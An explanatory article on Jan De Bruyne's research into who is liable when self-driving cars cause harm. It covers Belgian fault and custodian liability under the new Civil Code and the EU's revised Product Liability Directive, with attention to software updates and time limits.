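# Jan De Bruyne on tort and product liability for autonomous vehicles

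## What did De Bruyne set out to answer, and why do self-driving cars make it hard?

Belgian legal scholar Jan De Bruyne studies who must pay when an autonomous vehicle (one whose software makes driving decisions) injures someone or damages property. This is mainly a question of tort law, the rules on compensation for harm outside contract. After an ordinary road accident, lawyers usually start by asking what a driver did wrong, but a self-driving car may have nobody on board who is driving. Since 2017, De Bruyne has worked on what Belgian and European law offer the victim in that situation.

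De Bruyne's doctorate, which he defended at Ghent University in September 2018, dealt with the liability of third-party certifiers, such as credit rating agencies and ship classification societies, which vouch for something that another party sells or operates. According to Singapore Management University's profile *Jan De Bruyne*, his interest in damage caused by AI systems grew out of that research. He had been an assistant at Ghent since 2012 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher on robots and tort law until October 2020. From October 2019 he also worked at KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law. He is now Professor of IT Law at KU Leuven and head of the centre, a post that researchportal.be's *Jan De Bruyne* dates from January 2024.

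### The main writings

The best-known text is *Liability for Damage Caused by Autonomous Vehicles* (De Bruyne and Tanghe 2017), which De Bruyne wrote with Jochen Tanghe for the Journal of European Tort Law after the pair had published a Dutch-language article in a Belgian law journal. They examined when users and producers would be liable under Belgian tort law and proposed solutions to some of the obstacles they found. They expected traffic to become much safer, but they also expected accidents to continue because autonomous and ordinary cars would share the road for a long time and recent crashes had shown flaws in the technology. They wrote that most of their findings also apply to other legal systems. This is more plausible for the liability of producers, which rests on a common EU directive, than for that of users and owners, which is largely a matter of national law.

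Two shorter texts followed in 2018, each on a question that the liability debate had tended to neglect. In *Merging self-driving cars with the Law*, De Bruyne and Werbrouck (2018) asked whether the EU's 1985 product liability rules suit a car whose software changes after its sale, using the time limits for claims as their test case. They also argued for settling liability early, because technical rules and test programmes might be partly in vain if producers hold back when they cannot tell what they will have to pay for. For this they relied on an earlier article by Maurice Schellekens about the "chilling effect" of liability law. The argument is plausible, but they offered no data on producers' decisions to support it.

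In *The Rise of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), De Bruyne and Cedric Vanleenhove asked which court would hear a case about an accident involving more than one country, and which country's law it would apply. Even a crash between two Croatian cars in Zagreb raises these questions if the victim wants to sue a Swedish software producer.

De Bruyne edited *Autonome motorvoertuigen*, a 2020 Dutch-language volume on the social impact of autonomous vehicles. The chapters he co-wrote for it cover more than liability. researchportal.be lists one with Francis wyffels on the path from motor vehicle to autonomous robot, and one with Koen Tanghe on whether the autonomous vehicle is revolutionary. The chapter closest to tort law, written with Marc Kruithof and Thomas Verheyen, is about attributing traffic accidents to autonomous vehicles.

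De Bruyne returned to Belgian law as a whole in *Autonomous Vehicles and Civil Liability in Belgium* (2024), a book chapter written with Orian Dheu, Peggy Valcke and Ilse Samoy. The chapter starts from the fact that Belgium has no special liability regime for autonomous vehicles, so victims have to rely on the existing rules. In *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, De Bruyne and Wannes Ooms cover AI systems in general and treat vehicles as one example among several. They ask which difficulties remain after the EU's recent legislation, and point to the continuing importance of national law, problems of proof, and tort concepts that fit AI badly.

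### How a car takes over from its driver

De Bruyne and Vanleenhove base their legal analysis on a simple account of driving that divides it into five stages. For each stage, they describe the technology that can assist or replace the human.

| Stage | What a human does | What an autonomous vehicle uses |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Establishes where the car is and chooses a route | Lidar (which locates objects with laser beams), GPS and digital maps |
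| Perception | Gathers data from the surroundings through the senses | Cameras, radar, lidar, infrared cameras and ultrasonic sensors |
| Interpretation | Turns that data into useful information | Software |
| Decision | Chooses, for instance, to change speed or direction | Software |
| Execution | Carries out the choice | Software |

The sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. Lidar shows where objects all around the car are and how they move. Radar reaches further and measures speed better, but it locates objects less precisely. Cameras detect colour, which the car needs in order to read traffic lights and signs.

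De Bruyne and Vanleenhove mention two accidents from 2016 that show how failures can arise at different stages. In the first, a fatal crash, perception failed because the sensors of a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer crossing the highway from the bright sky. In the second, a Google test car hit a bus because its software did not account for long vehicles being less inclined to stop and give way. This failure came at a later stage, in how the software interpreted the scene or what it decided to do. A victim who wants to show what went wrong may have to find out which stage failed, and different companies may have built the parts for each stage.

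Technology takes over the five stages gradually. At first it only informs the user, as a navigation system or a parking sensor does, helping with localisation, perception and interpretation but leaving the decision to the human. Next comes automation in a narrow sense, where the technology carries out the user's instructions but still makes no decisions. Finally, software begins to make its own choices, and the user's instructions become less important or even redundant. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove consider this ability to make choices the essence of a self-driving car.

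The boundary is less sharp in practice. Ordinary cruise control follows the user's instruction to hold a set speed. Adaptive cruise control also slows down for a car ahead, which is a small decision of its own. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove therefore treat today's driver assistance systems as forms of partial autonomy, and expect full autonomy to arrive gradually.

### Why the last step unsettles the law

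As long as a car's technology only gives the driver information or carries out the driver's commands, the law can treat the car as a tool and judge the person who uses it. As De Bruyne and Vanleenhove described it, the Belgian Highway Code was built on that assumption. It required every vehicle to have a driver, who had to be able to perform the necessary driving actions at all times and keep the vehicle under control. They thought this requirement could not last once software does the driving.

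De Bruyne and his co-authors give the example of a car that crosses a red light. If a human was driving, a court can hold that person to the rule they broke. If the software made the choice, the breach is the same, but it is no longer obvious who committed it. The law may not treat the person in the front seat as the "driver", and even if it does, it is doubtful whether that person should answer for a violation the software caused. The co-authors therefore speak of the "user" of an autonomous vehicle, and keep the word "driver" for places where that status has legal effects.

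The difficulty varies from car to car. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the EU*, De Bruyne's lecture slides from about 2020, sorts cases by how the human and the software interact. Where the human is in control, fault liability works as it always has. De Bruyne also sees no problem in applying it where the human has no control or supervision, presumably because the user has done no driving for a court to judge. The legal answer is then clear, but it may be a poor one for the victim, who has to look for someone else to pay. The hard cases lie in between, where the software drives and a person is supposed to watch and overrule it. A court then has to decide whether that person could have predicted what the car would do, and whether they should have stepped in.

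### The forecast and the roads

De Bruyne and Tanghe cited predictions that fully autonomous vehicles could be available within five to twenty years (2022 to 2037). In his comment with Werbrouck, De Bruyne put it at "within five years". They cited a 2016 guide by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and a 2014 report by the insurance market Lloyd's. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove cited the same page of the RAND guide for the longer range, so new evidence does not explain the difference. In his slides of about 2020, De Bruyne still gave five to twenty years but added a question mark.

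The early end of the range is accurate if "available" means available somewhere. In October 2020, Waymo, Google's sister company, opened rides without a human driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area in Arizona. The change came more slowly in Europe, where the EU adopted technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first only for small production series.

Belgium began with trials of self-driving cars, and wider use required a change in the law. In late 2017, the Flemish government decided to invest €3 million in a test project that aimed to put self-driving cars on public roads by 2019. ALTIUS's *Autonomous vehicles*, an early note by a Belgian law firm, concluded that cars without a driver could not use Belgian roads until the legislator amended the traffic code. Lexgo's *Autonomous vehicles in Belgium*, an article on a legal news site, also described fully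 autonomous vehicles as prohibited when it was published.

As of late 2026, the forecast date for full autonomy is still about eleven years away. If De Bruyne is right that supervision is the hard case, that date matters less for liability, because the legal problems begin earlier, with cars that make some decisions while a person remains responsible for watching them.

### Four routes to compensation

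A victim in Belgium can seek compensation from four parties, and the claims differ in what the victim has to prove.

- Fault liability targets the person whose wrongful conduct caused the harm, often the user of the car, and the victim must prove the fault, the damage and the causal link between them.
- Custodian liability targets the person with independent power of direction and control over the car, normally its owner, and the victim must prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the damage.
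- Product liability targets the producer of the car or of a component, and the victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link.
- Article 29bis of the motor insurance act of 1989 targets the insurer of a vehicle involved in the accident, and a victim such as a pedestrian or cyclist must prove that involvement and the resulting injury, but nobody's fault.

De Bruyne and Vanleenhove expected traffic liability to shift from fault to strict liability, which does not depend on wrongful conduct. Victims would then more often seek compensation from the producer of the vehicle or the software. De Bruyne and Werbrouck add that victims also have a practical reason to do this, since producers have the money to pay damages.

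Under strict liability, a victim no longer has to show that a person acted wrongly, but may still have to show that a machine was defective. De Bruyne and Ooms explain that this can be difficult and expensive because the system may be a "black box" that changes as it learns, many parties contribute to it, and the victim often lacks both the expertise and the access needed to build a case. Sometimes there is no visible malfunction. In their example, an AI tool gives a wrong medical diagnosis, but the error alone does not show that the algorithm was defective.

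The insurance route avoids most of this, since the victim does not need to know why the car did what it did. But it covers less. Lexgo notes that the insurer pays for injury, death and damaged clothing. A cyclist knocked down by an autonomous car can claim for a broken leg and a torn jacket, but has to use one of the other routes for the bicycle.

The legal texts behind these routes have changed since De Bruyne began. In 2017 the general rules on fault and defective things were still in the Napoleonic Code of 1804. As *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law* (2025) recounts, Book 6 of the new Civil Code replaced Articles 1382 to 1386 of that code. It took effect on 1 January 2025, so even the chapter with Dheu, Valcke and Samoy appeared before the new rules applied. Book 6 also contains Belgium's product liability rules, in Articles 6.41 to 6.55. ALTIUS's *The new Product Liability Directive* pointed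 out that the legislator had not yet aligned those articles with the revised EU directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. All four routes remain open, but Book 6 defines fault and defect in new words, so the conclusions that De Bruyne and his co-authors drew from the old articles do not automatically carry over.

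## When is the user or owner of the car liable?

In Belgium, the user is liable for their own fault, and the owner is usually liable for defects in the car. A claim against the user depends first on whether someone who lets software drive still counts as the driver.

### The driver requirement

Articles 8.1 and 8.3 of the Highway Code of 1975 require every vehicle to have a driver who keeps it under control. Wallex's *Arrêté royal désignant les infractions par degré aux règlements généraux* lists Article 8.3 among traffic offences. The code defines a driver as anyone who steers a vehicle, or who leads or guards animals (Wallex, *Arrêté royal portant règlement général sur la police de la circulation routière*, 1975).

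The person in the front seat of a self-driving car does not obviously steer it, but ALTIUS found that they could still count as the driver. Neither the code nor the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, from which the Belgian requirement comes, explicitly obliges drivers to keep hold of the wheel. Drivers do have to be in the car and able to take over, which rules out the back seat. On this reading, a user who supervises the software is the driver. If the user cannot take over, the car has no driver and should not be on the road. The user may therefore gain little from not being the driver, since a court could blame them for sending the car out.

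Since May 2018, Article 59/1 of the code has allowed the minister responsible for road traffic to exempt test vehicles from the code's provisions for a limited time, so that an operator can supervise the car from a control room. This exemption from traffic rules does not settle who pays after an accident. Since July 2022, under Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention, a car meets the convention's driver requirement while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national rules on construction and use. Belgium can therefore change its own driver requirement without breaching the convention.

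Belgium's 1975 road rules still apply to an accident in late 2026. A federal code and three regional ones will replace them on 1 June 2027, according to codedelaroute.be's *Code de la voie publique* (2024). That is nine months later than originally planned. newmobility.news' *Belgium’s new road code delayed to 2027* (2025) attributes the delay to coordination problems between the federal and regional authorities, and the road safety institute Vias reports that the new date is official.

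### Does the user answer for a red light that the software ran?

Suppose a self-driving car goes through a red light and hits a cyclist while its user is watching the road. Article 6.6 of the new Civil Code, as translated in Linklaters' *Civil Code* (2024), covers two forms of fault: breach of a legal rule that requires or prohibits certain conduct, and breach of the general standard of care.

A 2026 article in the Journal of European Tort Law applies these provisions to AI. Breaching a rule that prescribes specific behaviour is itself a fault, so the court does not ask whether a reasonable person would have done better. But only someone the rule applies to can breach it. The rule on red lights applies to drivers, so if the car runs a red light, a user whom the Highway Code treats as the driver has, on the face of it, committed a fault.

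Some traffic rules leave more room for judgement, such as the code's requirement that drivers adapt their speed to the weather, visibility and traffic. A court can hardly apply such a rule without asking what a careful driver would have done.

Under the old Civil Code, the user could also dispute fault on subjective grounds, because fault required that a person act of their own free will and be capable of judging the consequences. Article 6.6 no longer mentions these requirements. Marc Kruithof, one of De Bruyne's co-authors, argues that little has changed, because the grounds that excuse a fault now have the same effect. In practice, the user of a self-driving car now argues on these grounds that the fault is excused, rather than that there was no fault.

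### Can an unforeseeable manoeuvre excuse the user?

The obvious excuse is force majeure. Under Article 6.7, people are not liable for fault if they could not comply with the rule of conduct, unless their own fault made compliance impossible. The court considers whether the event was unforeseeable or unavoidable, but neither is a separate requirement, so a defendant can succeed without showing both.

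The 2026 article suggests that this defence may help a supervising user. Manufacturers program their cars to obey traffic rules, so the user has little reason to expect the car to ignore a red light. If it does, the event is external to the user's will, much like an ordinary driver's sudden heart attack or loss of consciousness. The article calls it only conceivable that courts will accept this defence. Oddly, a more blatant violation by the car would give the user a better excuse.

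The contrary argument is that this same unpredictability makes harm of some kind always foreseeable, because people who use a system that acts and learns by itself should know that it may one day do something dangerous. Scholars have made this argument about the general standard of care, under which a defendant need not have foreseen the exact damage, the victim or the extent of the loss. A court could also use it to reject a plea of force majeure.

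Taken to its conclusion, however, the argument would almost eliminate the excuse. Every user knows that software can fail, just as every driver knows that a tyre can burst. If that general knowledge made every failure foreseeable, fault liability would come close to strict liability for anyone who switches the system on. It seems more sensible to look at the particular manoeuvre and at how much time the user had to react. A user who sees that the car is not slowing down for a red light 100 metres ahead can brake, even if the car's behaviour is surprising. If the car is waiting at the light and suddenly accelerates into the junction, compliance may be impossible. The car's history also matters, because a user who saw it ignore a red light the week before and kept using the system will find it hard to argue that the second failure was unforeseeable.

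### What a careful user still has to do

The user may have fallen short of the general standard of care even if nobody has broken a specific traffic rule. The court compares the user with a prudent and reasonable person in the same circumstances. It may consider factors such as the foreseeable consequences of the conduct, the state of the technology, and the size of the risk compared with the effort needed to avoid it. It may also consider the user's profession and experience, though in principle not their character or intelligence. A court could therefore expect more from a professional test driver than from someone who has just rented the car.

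Using the system can itself be a fault. The 2026 article gives the example of extreme weather for which the car may not have had enough training. Because letting the software drive through a snowstorm is the user's own choice, the user will also have difficulty relying on force majeure, which does not cover an impossibility that results from one's own fault.

If the choice to use the system was reasonable, the court can ask whether the user had an effective opportunity to intervene. A supervising user can make a mistake by failing to brake in time or by grabbing the wheel when the car had the situation under control. Choosing correctly is difficult, especially if there are only a few seconds to decide. An intervention that turned out badly is not necessarily careless, because the standard of care compares the user with a reasonable person at that moment, not with someone who has studied the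 recording afterwards.

A user may also be at fault for refusing a software update. Installing an update usually takes little effort, so a court weighing that effort against the risk will often find a user who ignored a safety update for months at fault. It may decide differently if the update arrived an hour before the accident or if the notice did not mention safety.

In Belgian law, complying with specific rules does not release a person from the general standard of care. The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court for civil cases, has held that railway companies building unguarded level crossings must observe both their regulatory obligations and their duty of care. By the same logic, a user who kept to the conditions in the car's manual could still be at fault for ignoring an obvious danger.

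### Did the user's fault cause the damage?

A fault leads to liability only if it caused the damage. The basic test in Article 6.18 is whether the damage would have occurred in the same way without the fault. To apply it, the court replaces the faulty conduct with lawful conduct and leaves everything else unchanged.

If a user is holding a phone when the car hits a cyclist, fault is easy to establish as long as the user counts as the driver, because the Highway Code prohibits drivers from holding a phone in a moving vehicle. The court still has to decide whether the user could have prevented the collision by watching the road. If the car swerved so late that nobody could have reacted, holding the phone did not cause the injury and the user is not liable for it.

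Often the court will not know whether the user's fault caused the damage. Article 6.22 then allows partial compensation in proportion to the probability that it did. For illustration, if the cyclist's loss is €100,000 and there is a 40% chance that an attentive user would have stopped the car, the user would owe €40,000. There is no minimum probability, but the probability must not be purely hypothetical. Before 2025, Belgian courts could reach the same result by compensating the loss of a chance.

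The basic test can also extend liability very far, because Belgian law treats all necessary causes as equal. In one example from the 2026 article, a driver declines a software update, the car causes an accident, and toxic substances end up in a river. If the update would have prevented the accident, declining it is also a cause of the pollution, and the driver could owe an enormous amount in compensation.

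For such cases, Article 6.18 now excludes liability if the link is so remote that it would be manifestly unreasonable to attribute the damage to the defendant. The court considers in particular how unlikely the damage was given the normal consequences of the act, and whether the act contributed meaningfully to the damage. When parliament discussed unlikely damage, it referred to a man who had a fatal heart attack after seeing an accident that involved his car but not him. The usual example of a minor contribution is an owner who leaves the keys in the ignition, after which a thief takes the car and causes an accident.

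Foreseeability thus matters twice, as *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law* observes, first in deciding whether there was a fault and again in deciding how far liability extends. The user in the river example could invoke the exception but might not succeed, because the word "manifestly" restricts it to exceptional cases, and a traffic accident is a fairly normal consequence of leaving a safety flaw in a car.

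### When nobody knows which party caused the accident

Several companies may have made mistakes with a self-driving car, and it may be impossible to find out which mistake caused the damage. Article 6.23 covers this situation if several similar acts, for which different people are liable, exposed the victim to the risk that materialised, and nobody can show which act caused the damage. Each person is then liable in proportion to the probability that their act was the cause.

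The 2026 article applies the rule to a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian. The AI system clearly malfunctioned, but the error may lie in the algorithm, the sensors, the training data or a missing update. The table divides a €200,000 loss among four parties. The percentages are illustrative, and a court would need expert evidence to estimate them.

| Party | Possible cause | Illustrative probability | Amount owed |
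|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | Flawed algorithm or training data | 40% | €80,000 |
| Sensor supplier | Inaccurate sensor data | 25% | €50,000 |
| Car manufacturer | Poor integration of the parts | 20% | €40,000 |
| User | Failure to install an update | 15% | €30,000 |

A party that proves its act did not cause the damage owes nothing. Suppose the sensor supplier uses the car's logs to show that the sensors recorded the pedestrian correctly. If the relative likelihood of the other causes stays the same, the probability that the developer caused the damage rises to about 53%, the manufacturer's to 27% and the user's to 20%. The user then owes €40,000 instead of €30,000. Every defendant therefore has a financial interest in access to the logs, but the user is probably the least able to interpret them.

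Proportional liability has a drawback for the pedestrian. If the evidence showed that the algorithm and the missing update were both necessary for the accident, Article 6.19 would allow her to claim the full €200,000 from either party, and whoever paid could recover a share from the other. Under Article 6.23, she has to collect from each party separately, and she loses €80,000 if the developer is bankrupt.

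Article 6.23 probably also fits this example less neatly than the 2026 article suggests. The acts must be "similar", and a private user who ignores an update has not done quite the same thing as a company that supplies a bad sensor. Each party must also be liable for its act, so a user who installed every update and paid attention does not belong in the table. In practice the pedestrian would normally turn to a motor insurer first, so the division would mostly matter to those who ultimately pay.

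### The owner as custodian

The owner may have to pay even if nobody made a mistake in using the car. The custodian's strict liability for defects is now in Article 6.16, which presumes that the owner is the custodian. The owner can rebut this by proving that someone else had custody.

Force majeure under Article 6.7 protects a person only against liability for fault, so it does not help a custodian. In the red-light example, someone who both owns and uses the car could convince the court that its manoeuvre was completely unforeseeable and still have to compensate the cyclist, because the manoeuvre revealed a defect. By stressing how strangely the car behaved, the owner may make it easier for the cyclist to show that it was unsafe.

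Custody depends on independent control, and self-driving cars make it less clear who has that control. An owner who chooses the car's journeys and looks after its maintenance is likely to remain the custodian unless the courts decide otherwise, because Article 6.16 refers to control over the thing as a whole and the owner has to disprove custody. One could still argue that the manufacturer has custody of the software, or even of the car, because it may be able to change how the car drives through an update that the owner cannot inspect. Under a long-term lease, the custodian may be the lessee instead of the owner, because the lessee can have all the practical control.

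Under Article 6.21, a strictly liable person, such as a custodian who has to pay, can recover the full amount from the person whose fault created the conditions for that liability, for instance a software company that released an update without proper testing. The custodian then has to prove the company's fault, a difficulty that strict liability spared the victim. This is one reason why claims may eventually move towards producers, as De Bruyne and Vanleenhove expected.

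Another question is whether software is a "thing". The French text of Article 6.16 uses the term *chose corporelle*, a tangible thing, which seems to exclude software on its own. Belgian product liability law also defines a product as a tangible good, yet Association Henri Capitant (2025) reports that lawyers accept that it applies to software. This supports only an argument by analogy, because the two regimes have different aims and hold different people liable.

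The answer should not matter much for most car accidents. The car is tangible, and a car whose software makes it run red lights is itself unsafe. It matters more if the error lies outside the vehicle, for example in a map service or a traffic control system that sends the car wrong information.

Book 6 has also changed what counts as a defect. Under the old case law, a thing was defective if it had an abnormal characteristic that could cause harm, and courts compared it with a normal model of the same thing. That comparison worked well for a car with a broken brake but less well for software that made the same mistake in every car of the series, because no individual car deviated from the others. Under Article 6.16, a thing is now defective if, because of one of its characteristics, it does not offer the safety that people can legitimately expect in the circumstances. The legislator took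 this test from product liability, so decisions about manufacturers may also influence claims against owners. The new test should make it easier to classify errors across a whole series as defects, but it does not specify how safe people may expect a self-driving car to be.

### The EU proposal on fault

A victim who sues a user still has to prove fault and causation. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier. Courts would have been able to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and under certain conditions they would have presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage and, in principle, that there was fault. *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI* (De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing, 2023)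 evaluates this proposal together with the one for new product liability rules.

De Bruyne and Ooms criticised the proposal in their handbook chapter for not making clear what "fault" meant. It left the definition to national law, and Belgian law then still included the subjective element in fault. It was uncertain whether a Belgian victim would have to prove that element before the presumption could apply, or whether the directive would allow Belgium to require it. The proposal's clause on stricter national rules did not resolve this. Book 6 would have removed much of the problem, at least if Kruithof is wrong and the subjective element has disappeared.

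The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and it has since done so. Belgian courts therefore have to decide claims against users of self-driving cars under Book 6 of the Belgian Civil Code and the ordinary rules of evidence.

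## When is the manufacturer liable?

A manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the company did nothing wrong. De Bruyne and his co-authors expect such claims to become more important as software takes over the driving.

### Why claims may move to producers

De Bruyne and Werbrouck argue that as cars become more autonomous, drivers are less likely to be at fault for accidents. Victims will then succeed less often by proving driver fault, and a fully autonomous car may have no driver to sue. They would be left with claims against the companies that built the car or wrote its software.

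Victims may not notice much of this shift, because they can often claim from the car's custodian or a motor insurer instead of suing the producer. The custodian or insurer may then try to recover the money from the producer.

### Can liability delay the technology?

Schellekens's 2015 article on the "chilling effect" warned that liability law could delay the introduction of automated cars. De Bruyne and Werbrouck used this warning to criticise legislators for concentrating on technical rules. In September 2017, for example, the US House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which never became law. It would have exempted up to 25,000 autonomous vehicles from existing safety standards in the first year, and later up to 100,000 a year, if manufacturers could show that the vehicles were at least as safe overall. In Europe, the expert group GEAR 2030 called for large-scale tests and considered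 the existing liability and insurance directives sufficient for systems expected by 2020.

De Bruyne and Werbrouck expected problems after that date, so they wanted lawyers and technical experts to work together at EU level to review every part of the 1985 Directive.

Their argument supports a review, but it does not settle whether liability should become stricter or more lenient. A manufacturer may hold back because its liability is unpredictable, which clearer rules would help with, or because it is predictable but too high, which stricter rules would make worse. De Bruyne and Ooms later warned that people may also hesitate to use AI systems if those harmed by them are less well protected than victims of other products. The EU eventually made the rules clearer and, in most respects, stricter.

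### Which directive applies to which car?

The new rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). They apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 Directive still covers earlier products. The original text applied the new rules only after 9 December, a date that ALTIUS and others repeated. Read literally, that left products marketed on 9 December under neither directive, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

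A car reaches the market when someone first supplies it in the EU for distribution, consumption or use. If an importer delivers a car to a dealer in November 2026 and the dealer sells it in February 2027, the 1985 Directive should still apply. Because claims can arise for ten years, courts may have to apply it to accidents as late as December 2036.

Under both directives, the victim can claim for death, injury and damage to other property, but not for the defective car itself. The revised Directive removes the €500 threshold for property damage, as ALTIUS notes, so a cyclist can claim for a €400 bicycle.

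### Is software a product?

The 1985 Directive covers "all movables", which leaves unclear whether software counts. Belgium's implementing law added to the doubt by referring to tangible goods. According to De Bruyne and Werbrouck, De Bruyne and Tanghe concluded in 2017 that the directive covers software. De Bruyne and Ooms were more cautious, because neither the European Court of Justice nor the Belgian Court of Cassation had decided the question.

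A victim who sues the carmaker can usually avoid the question of whether software is a product, because the car itself is a product and faulty software can make it defective. The question matters more if the victim wants to sue the software developer, for example because the carmaker is bankrupt.

Article 4 of the revised Directive defines software as a product. Under the recitals of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), it does not matter whether the software runs in the car or in the cloud. Information, including source code as such, is not a product. A developer who offers free and open-source software outside a commercial activity is not liable under the directive, but a carmaker that builds this software into its cars is.

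The revised Directive also covers "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. One example is a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A related service within the carmaker's control counts as a component of the car, so a victim can sue the carmaker if wrong traffic data from such a service makes the car unsafe. Internet access is not a related service, but a car that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may itself be defective.

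If a defective component makes the car defective, the carmaker and the component's manufacturer can each owe the victim the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, so a Belgian victim doesn't have to sue a developer in California or Shenzhen.

### How much safety may the public expect?

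Under the 1985 Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may legitimately expect, a test that Book 6 later adopted for custodians. The expectations of the general public count, not those of the individual victim. De Bruyne and Tanghe warned in 2017 that this standard comes close to demanding absolute safety from self-driving cars.

Suppose self-driving cars cause ten deaths in a period in which human drivers would have caused a hundred. A court applying the "risk-utility test", which weighs a design's risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative, might find the cars acceptable. But under the expectations test, each victim's family can argue that nobody expects a car to drive into a pedestrian. Manufacturers can strengthen that argument by advertising their cars as safer than human drivers.

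De Bruyne and Ooms expect the safety standard to be very high in mobility, but they stress that it is vague and leaves judges wide discretion. A judge could reject a claim if neither a careful human driver nor any comparable system could have avoided the crash. They add that such comparisons are difficult with new and opaque technology, so manufacturers cannot count on a claim being rejected on this ground.

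The revised Directive does little to lower the standard. Article 7 keeps the expectations test, and a product is now also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, cybersecurity requirements, recalls and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning.

A manufacturer also cannot make an unsafe car safe by adding warnings. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as when the user of a machine loses concentration. The same reasoning applies to a person who has to supervise a car for hours and stops watching the road. The carmaker would then not be able to defend itself by pointing to a warning in the manual.

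Manufacturers get some protection against hindsight. Under Article 7(3), a car is not defective merely because a better car or a better version of its software exists. A victim can still use the improvement as evidence, but must show that the older version was not safe enough.

### Defects that arise after the sale

Under the 1985 Directive, a producer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered circulation. This defence makes sense for a bicycle that someone damaged after buying it, but it suits a self-driving car much less well because the manufacturer may itself introduce the defect with an update years after the sale.

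The revised Directive keeps the defence but restricts it through the concept of "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it supplies, authorises or consents to a component, an update or a modification. It also has control as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through another company. Almost any self-driving car with online updates will therefore remain within its manufacturer's control for years.

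While that control lasts, Article 11(2) prevents the manufacturer from relying on the later appearance of a defect if the defect results from:

- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a related service;
- the lack of an update that was necessary for safety;
- a substantial modification of the car.

The manufacturer has no general duty to provide updates. But if it stops providing them and the car becomes unsafe as a result, it can no longer argue that the car was safe when it left the factory. The analysis is different if the manufacturer offered the update and the user refused it.

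The same rule covers changes that a car makes by learning. According to the European Parliament and Council, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

A carmaker does not give consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to prohibit an accessory. If an owner installs another company's driving software without the carmaker's approval, the carmaker is not liable for that software on the basis of control. It is less clear when control ends. A company might announce that it will stop supporting a model after twelve years but remain technically able to send updates. Article 4(5) refers to the ability to supply updates, which suggests that an announcement alone does not end control.

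### The ten-year limit and the old brakes

Under both directives, victims have three years to claim from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable party. Their claim against the producer also expires ten years after the product entered circulation, unless they have started proceedings by then. De Bruyne and Werbrouck showed in 2018 why the ten-year limit is poorly suited to cars that change through updates.

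In one example, someone buys a self-driving car in 2018. The manufacturer updates the software in 2027, and in 2036 a defect in the original brakes causes damage. The manufacturer's liability depends on whether the update turned the car into a new product.

If the update created a new product, a new ten-year period started in 2027 for the whole car, including the brakes. The producer then has to pay for damage caused by eighteen-year-old brakes that nobody has changed, although the limit should have protected it from such old claims. If the update did not create a new product, the period ended in 2028. Anyone the car injures after that has no claim against the producer under the directive, even though De Bruyne and Werbrouck put the average age of cars at twelve to fifteen years.

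To decide between these outcomes, De Bruyne and Werbrouck turned to the European Commission's 2016 guide to EU product rules. Under the guide, important changes to a product's original performance, purpose or type may create a new product, while updates that do not affect compliance with the applicable requirements resemble maintenance. They concluded that the test should be how far the update changed the car's behaviour in traffic. The test is sensible, but the guide covered product safety, and a court did not have to follow it in a liability case.

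Ordinary cars also outlast ten years, so calling the time limits "inherently incompatible" with autonomous vehicles goes too far. Losing the claim against the manufacturer after that time matters more with a self-driving car because the victim may have no careless driver to sue instead, though the custodian's liability remains.

The revised Directive largely turns their two scenarios into law. Under Article 17, a "substantial modification" starts a new ten-year period. Article 4(18) refers first to the product safety rules for that type of product. If these contain no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

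The 1985 Directive applies to the car at first because the car dates from 2018. A substantial update in 2027 would probably bring it under the new rules, since the European Parliament and Council treat a substantially modified product as a new one that reaches the market when it is modified. The table shows how this reading applies to the example.

| Update in 2027 | End of the ten-year period | Claim over the brakes in 2036 |
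|---|---|---|
| Minor update by the manufacturer | 2028 | Too late |
| Substantial update by the manufacturer | 2037 | Possible against the manufacturer |
| Substantial update by another company outside the manufacturer's control, which then puts the car back on the market | 2037 for that company, probably 2028 for the manufacturer | The other company escapes liability if it proves that its update did not affect the brakes |

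The original manufacturer cannot use the defence in the last row, so the result that De Bruyne and Werbrouck criticised can still occur. But the age of the brakes may help the manufacturer in two ways. A product's expected lifespan affects how much safety people are entitled to expect, and brakes that wore out after 2027 were not defective at the time of the update. Neither argument is likely to help if the brakes had a design flaw from the beginning.

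The new definition can also lead to a different result from the 2018 test. Suppose a manufacturer sells a car in 2027 and plans from the start to enable unsupervised driving in 2032. The update greatly changes how the car behaves in traffic. But if the manufacturer foresaw the change in its initial risk assessment, the update may not be substantial under the fallback definition, in which case the claim still expires in 2037.

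It is also unclear what happens if the defect is in a minor update. If an error in the 2027 update caused a crash in 2030, the period for the 2018 car would already have ended. The victim could argue that the update, as software, is itself a product that reached the market in 2027. The recitals state only that a minor update does not affect the period for the original product, which does not rule out this argument.

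### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the state-of-the-art defence, a producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Under the 1985 Directive, the relevant knowledge is what existed when the product entered circulation. De Bruyne and Ooms point out that a manufacturer might use this defence for a self-learning system, even if a court accepts that the system's unpredictable behaviour was a defect.

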